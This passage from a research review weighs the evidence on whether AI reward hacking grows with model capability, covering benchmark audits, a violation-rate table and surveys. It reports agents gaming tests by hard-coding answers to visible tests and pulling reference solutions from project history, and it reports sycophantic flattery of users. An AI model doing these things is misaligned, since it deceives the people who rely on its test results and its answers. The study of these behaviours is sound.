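Instructions had an even larger effect. In a set of shorter programming problems, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one with instructions to stop and report faulty tests. Zhong and colleagues found no significant difference between the prompts on the original, solvable problems. The model had the same abilities in both cases, so almost all of the difference in cheating must come from w. Someone who compares two models without accounting for w can easily mistake a difference in willingness for a difference in capability.

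#### What a gap between tests measures

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest report that stronger models exploit proxies less. The study tested coding agents on 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined those features. It measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. The average gap was smaller for models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam used here as a coarse measure of capability.

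This result is less informative than it seems because all the models passed nearly all the visible tests. When a model passes every visible test, its gap is the share of hidden tests it fails. A careless programmer who passes every visible test and 60% of the hidden ones would have a gap of 40 points without exploiting anything. Stronger models write programs whose parts work together better, so we'd expect them to have a smaller gap even if the tendency to exploit tests never changed.

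Some of the failures were deliberate. One agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that stored answers to the visible tests instead of doing the work. But the average gap includes both such cases and ordinary bugs, and the comparison with MMLU doesn't separate them.

The gap also grew with project size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse as agents kept revising. This agrees with the other results on difficulty. A stronger model may exploit less on a given task, but people tend to give stronger models harder tasks.

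### The argument that hacking worsens as models improve

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view and try to explain why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". They argue that because a reward compresses complex human aims into a simple score, good and bad behaviour can receive the same score. Strong optimization then finds whichever behaviour is easier to produce, and a capable model may learn to manipulate the evaluator itself.

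This account plausibly explains why exploits exist and why training finds them, but it doesn't establish that exploitation increases with model size. Part of the survey's evidence comes from work on overoptimization curves, which shows that too much optimization against a fixed proxy does harm. Those experiments varied the amount of optimization, and Gao and colleagues' one direct comparison of policy sizes found almost no difference in overoptimization. The survey describes the pattern as consistent across model sizes, which is evidence that the problem persists as models grow, not that it worsens.

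One cited study, the 2024 paper on direct alignment methods, suggests the opposite. It found that smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length. If the proxy overrates length, a small model may exploit the proxy more than a large one does.

The better support comes from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In their survey, Wang and colleagues cite a study by Pandey and colleagues that gave twelve models a choice between truthful and flattering answers. Sycophantic tendencies grew with model capacity, which Wang and colleagues attribute to larger models being better at inferring what a user believes. This exploit takes skill, so a rise in f could outweigh the benefits of knowing more. But the study compared finished models rather than training several sizes on one proxy, so differences in how developers trained them could also have contributed.

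Wang and colleagues use "phase transition" for a development they fear, the point at which models stop exploiting isolated weaknesses and begin to model the evaluator. Like Pan and colleagues, they describe a change in kind, but theirs is not an experimental finding. They give no measured capability at which the change happens and no accompanying drop in true reward.

Wahi's framework, which builds on the same compression idea, also gives reason to doubt that greater reach leads to greater harm. A policy that can depart further from its original behaviour may move in directions where the evaluator remains accurate. Adding policies to the available set can't reduce the maximum gap between proxy and true reward, but the policy with the highest proxy reward may not be the one with the largest gap. The cleaning robot whose battery lasts for three rooms is a simple example.

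### Successive frontier models on the same tasks

The steepest reported changes come from *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, in which Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited runs where AI agents had passed a benchmark task to check whether each agent had earned its pass. They counted a violation only if the record showed a concrete exploit, a deliberate choice to use it and a connection to the grade. The table gives results for Anthropic and OpenAI models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-repair tasks.

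| Developer | Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Anthropic | Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Exploitation rose between the first two models from each developer, then dropped when each released a newer one. The first two models alone would give good reason to think that exploitation rises with capability, because the later models found exploits on many tasks where the earlier ones had not. For example, 70 tasks had a violation only by GPT-5.6 Sol, while one had a violation only by the earlier GPT-5.1.

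Passing fewer tasks explains little of the drop for Anthropic. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared tasks, and Fable 5 had committed violations on 12 of those. But on the 36 tasks that both passed, Fable 5 had violations on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four. So Fable 5.1 passed at least 20 tasks with no confirmed violation where Fable 5 had committed one. Fable 5 may have been taking shortcuts on tasks it could have solved without them, which the formula above doesn't account for.

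The conditions of the runs could explain part of both the rise and the fall. Most of the fall was in one kind of exploit, in which an agent found a reference solution through the project's stored history. Luo and colleagues didn't standardize access to that history or to the internet across models. If later runs blocked access more often, exploitation would fall even if newer models were just as likely to use the exploit when they had access. Luo and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive and don't attribute the fall to better alignment.

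A task counts as a violation if any passing attempt at it contains a violation, so extra attempts can raise the rate. A model that cheats on 20% of attempts would be counted as cheating on 20% of tasks with one attempt each, but on 67% with five. Extra attempts can't explain a rate of zero, but they make the size of a rise harder to interpret.

How easy a task is to exploit can matter more than which model attempts it. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation by the research organisation METR in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of runs on one benchmark and 0.7% on another, possibly because the scoring code was visible in the first. In their own audit, Fable 5.1 had a slightly higher violation rate than Fable 5 on the Terminal-Bench tasks, 3.0% against 1.5%. The rate changed in the opposite direction on SWE-Bench Pro, but the Terminal-Bench difference seems to be only one task.

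A wider comparison by Roth and colleagues shows no strong relationship. They tested twelve models on 21 games and reported how often each model exploited a planted weakness and how often it won without doing so. The correlation between these two average rates is about 0.33 across all twelve models, but about 0.08 without the weakest model, which also had one of the lowest exploitation rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 combined fairly high honest win rates with low exploitation, while GLM-5.1 won honestly almost as often as Sonnet but exploited weaknesses nearly three times as often.

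None of these comparisons isolates a capability threshold. The training experiments that held the reward fixed compared only a few sizes within any one model family. Exploitation fell or stayed flat with size in some of them, but Khalifa and colleagues found a large rise between the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models after both had learned from solutions that included some cheating. Two sizes can't show how abrupt that rise was. The frontier comparison contains large jumps, but the products differ in much more than capability, and the direction reverses with the next release. As in the simulators, finding a threshold would require testing many sizes with several seeds at each. The models would also need to come from one family and have the same access and instructions. Finally, the test would need an exploit that the smallest models can't carry out, because one that every model can carry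 out would only show how often models of each size use it.
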